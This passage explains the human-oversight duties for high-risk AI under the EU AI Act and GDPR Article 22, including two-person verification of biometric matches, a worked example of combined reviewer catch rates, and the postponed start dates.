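Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) quotes its aim, which is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The oversight has to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As appropriate, overseers must be able to:

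- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that Article 14 assumes reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. An organisation could answer that objection with records of seeded errors, audits and workloads, though the Act doesn't prescribe those particular measures.

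Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company might try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything, but Laux cites guidance from European data protection authorities that a "token gesture" isn't enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person on the loop who really monitors a system may provide better protection than one in the loop who signs off on each decision without thinking.

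For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 also bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Nor does it cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as those that unlock a phone.

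If two people each caught 60% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. If they both missed the same false match twice as often as that assumes (a coincident-failure ratio of 2), they would catch only 68%. Separate verification matters because someone who sees a colleague's approval first is more likely to repeat that colleague's mistake.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Annex III includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial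 fraud, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the invented platform's payment checks.
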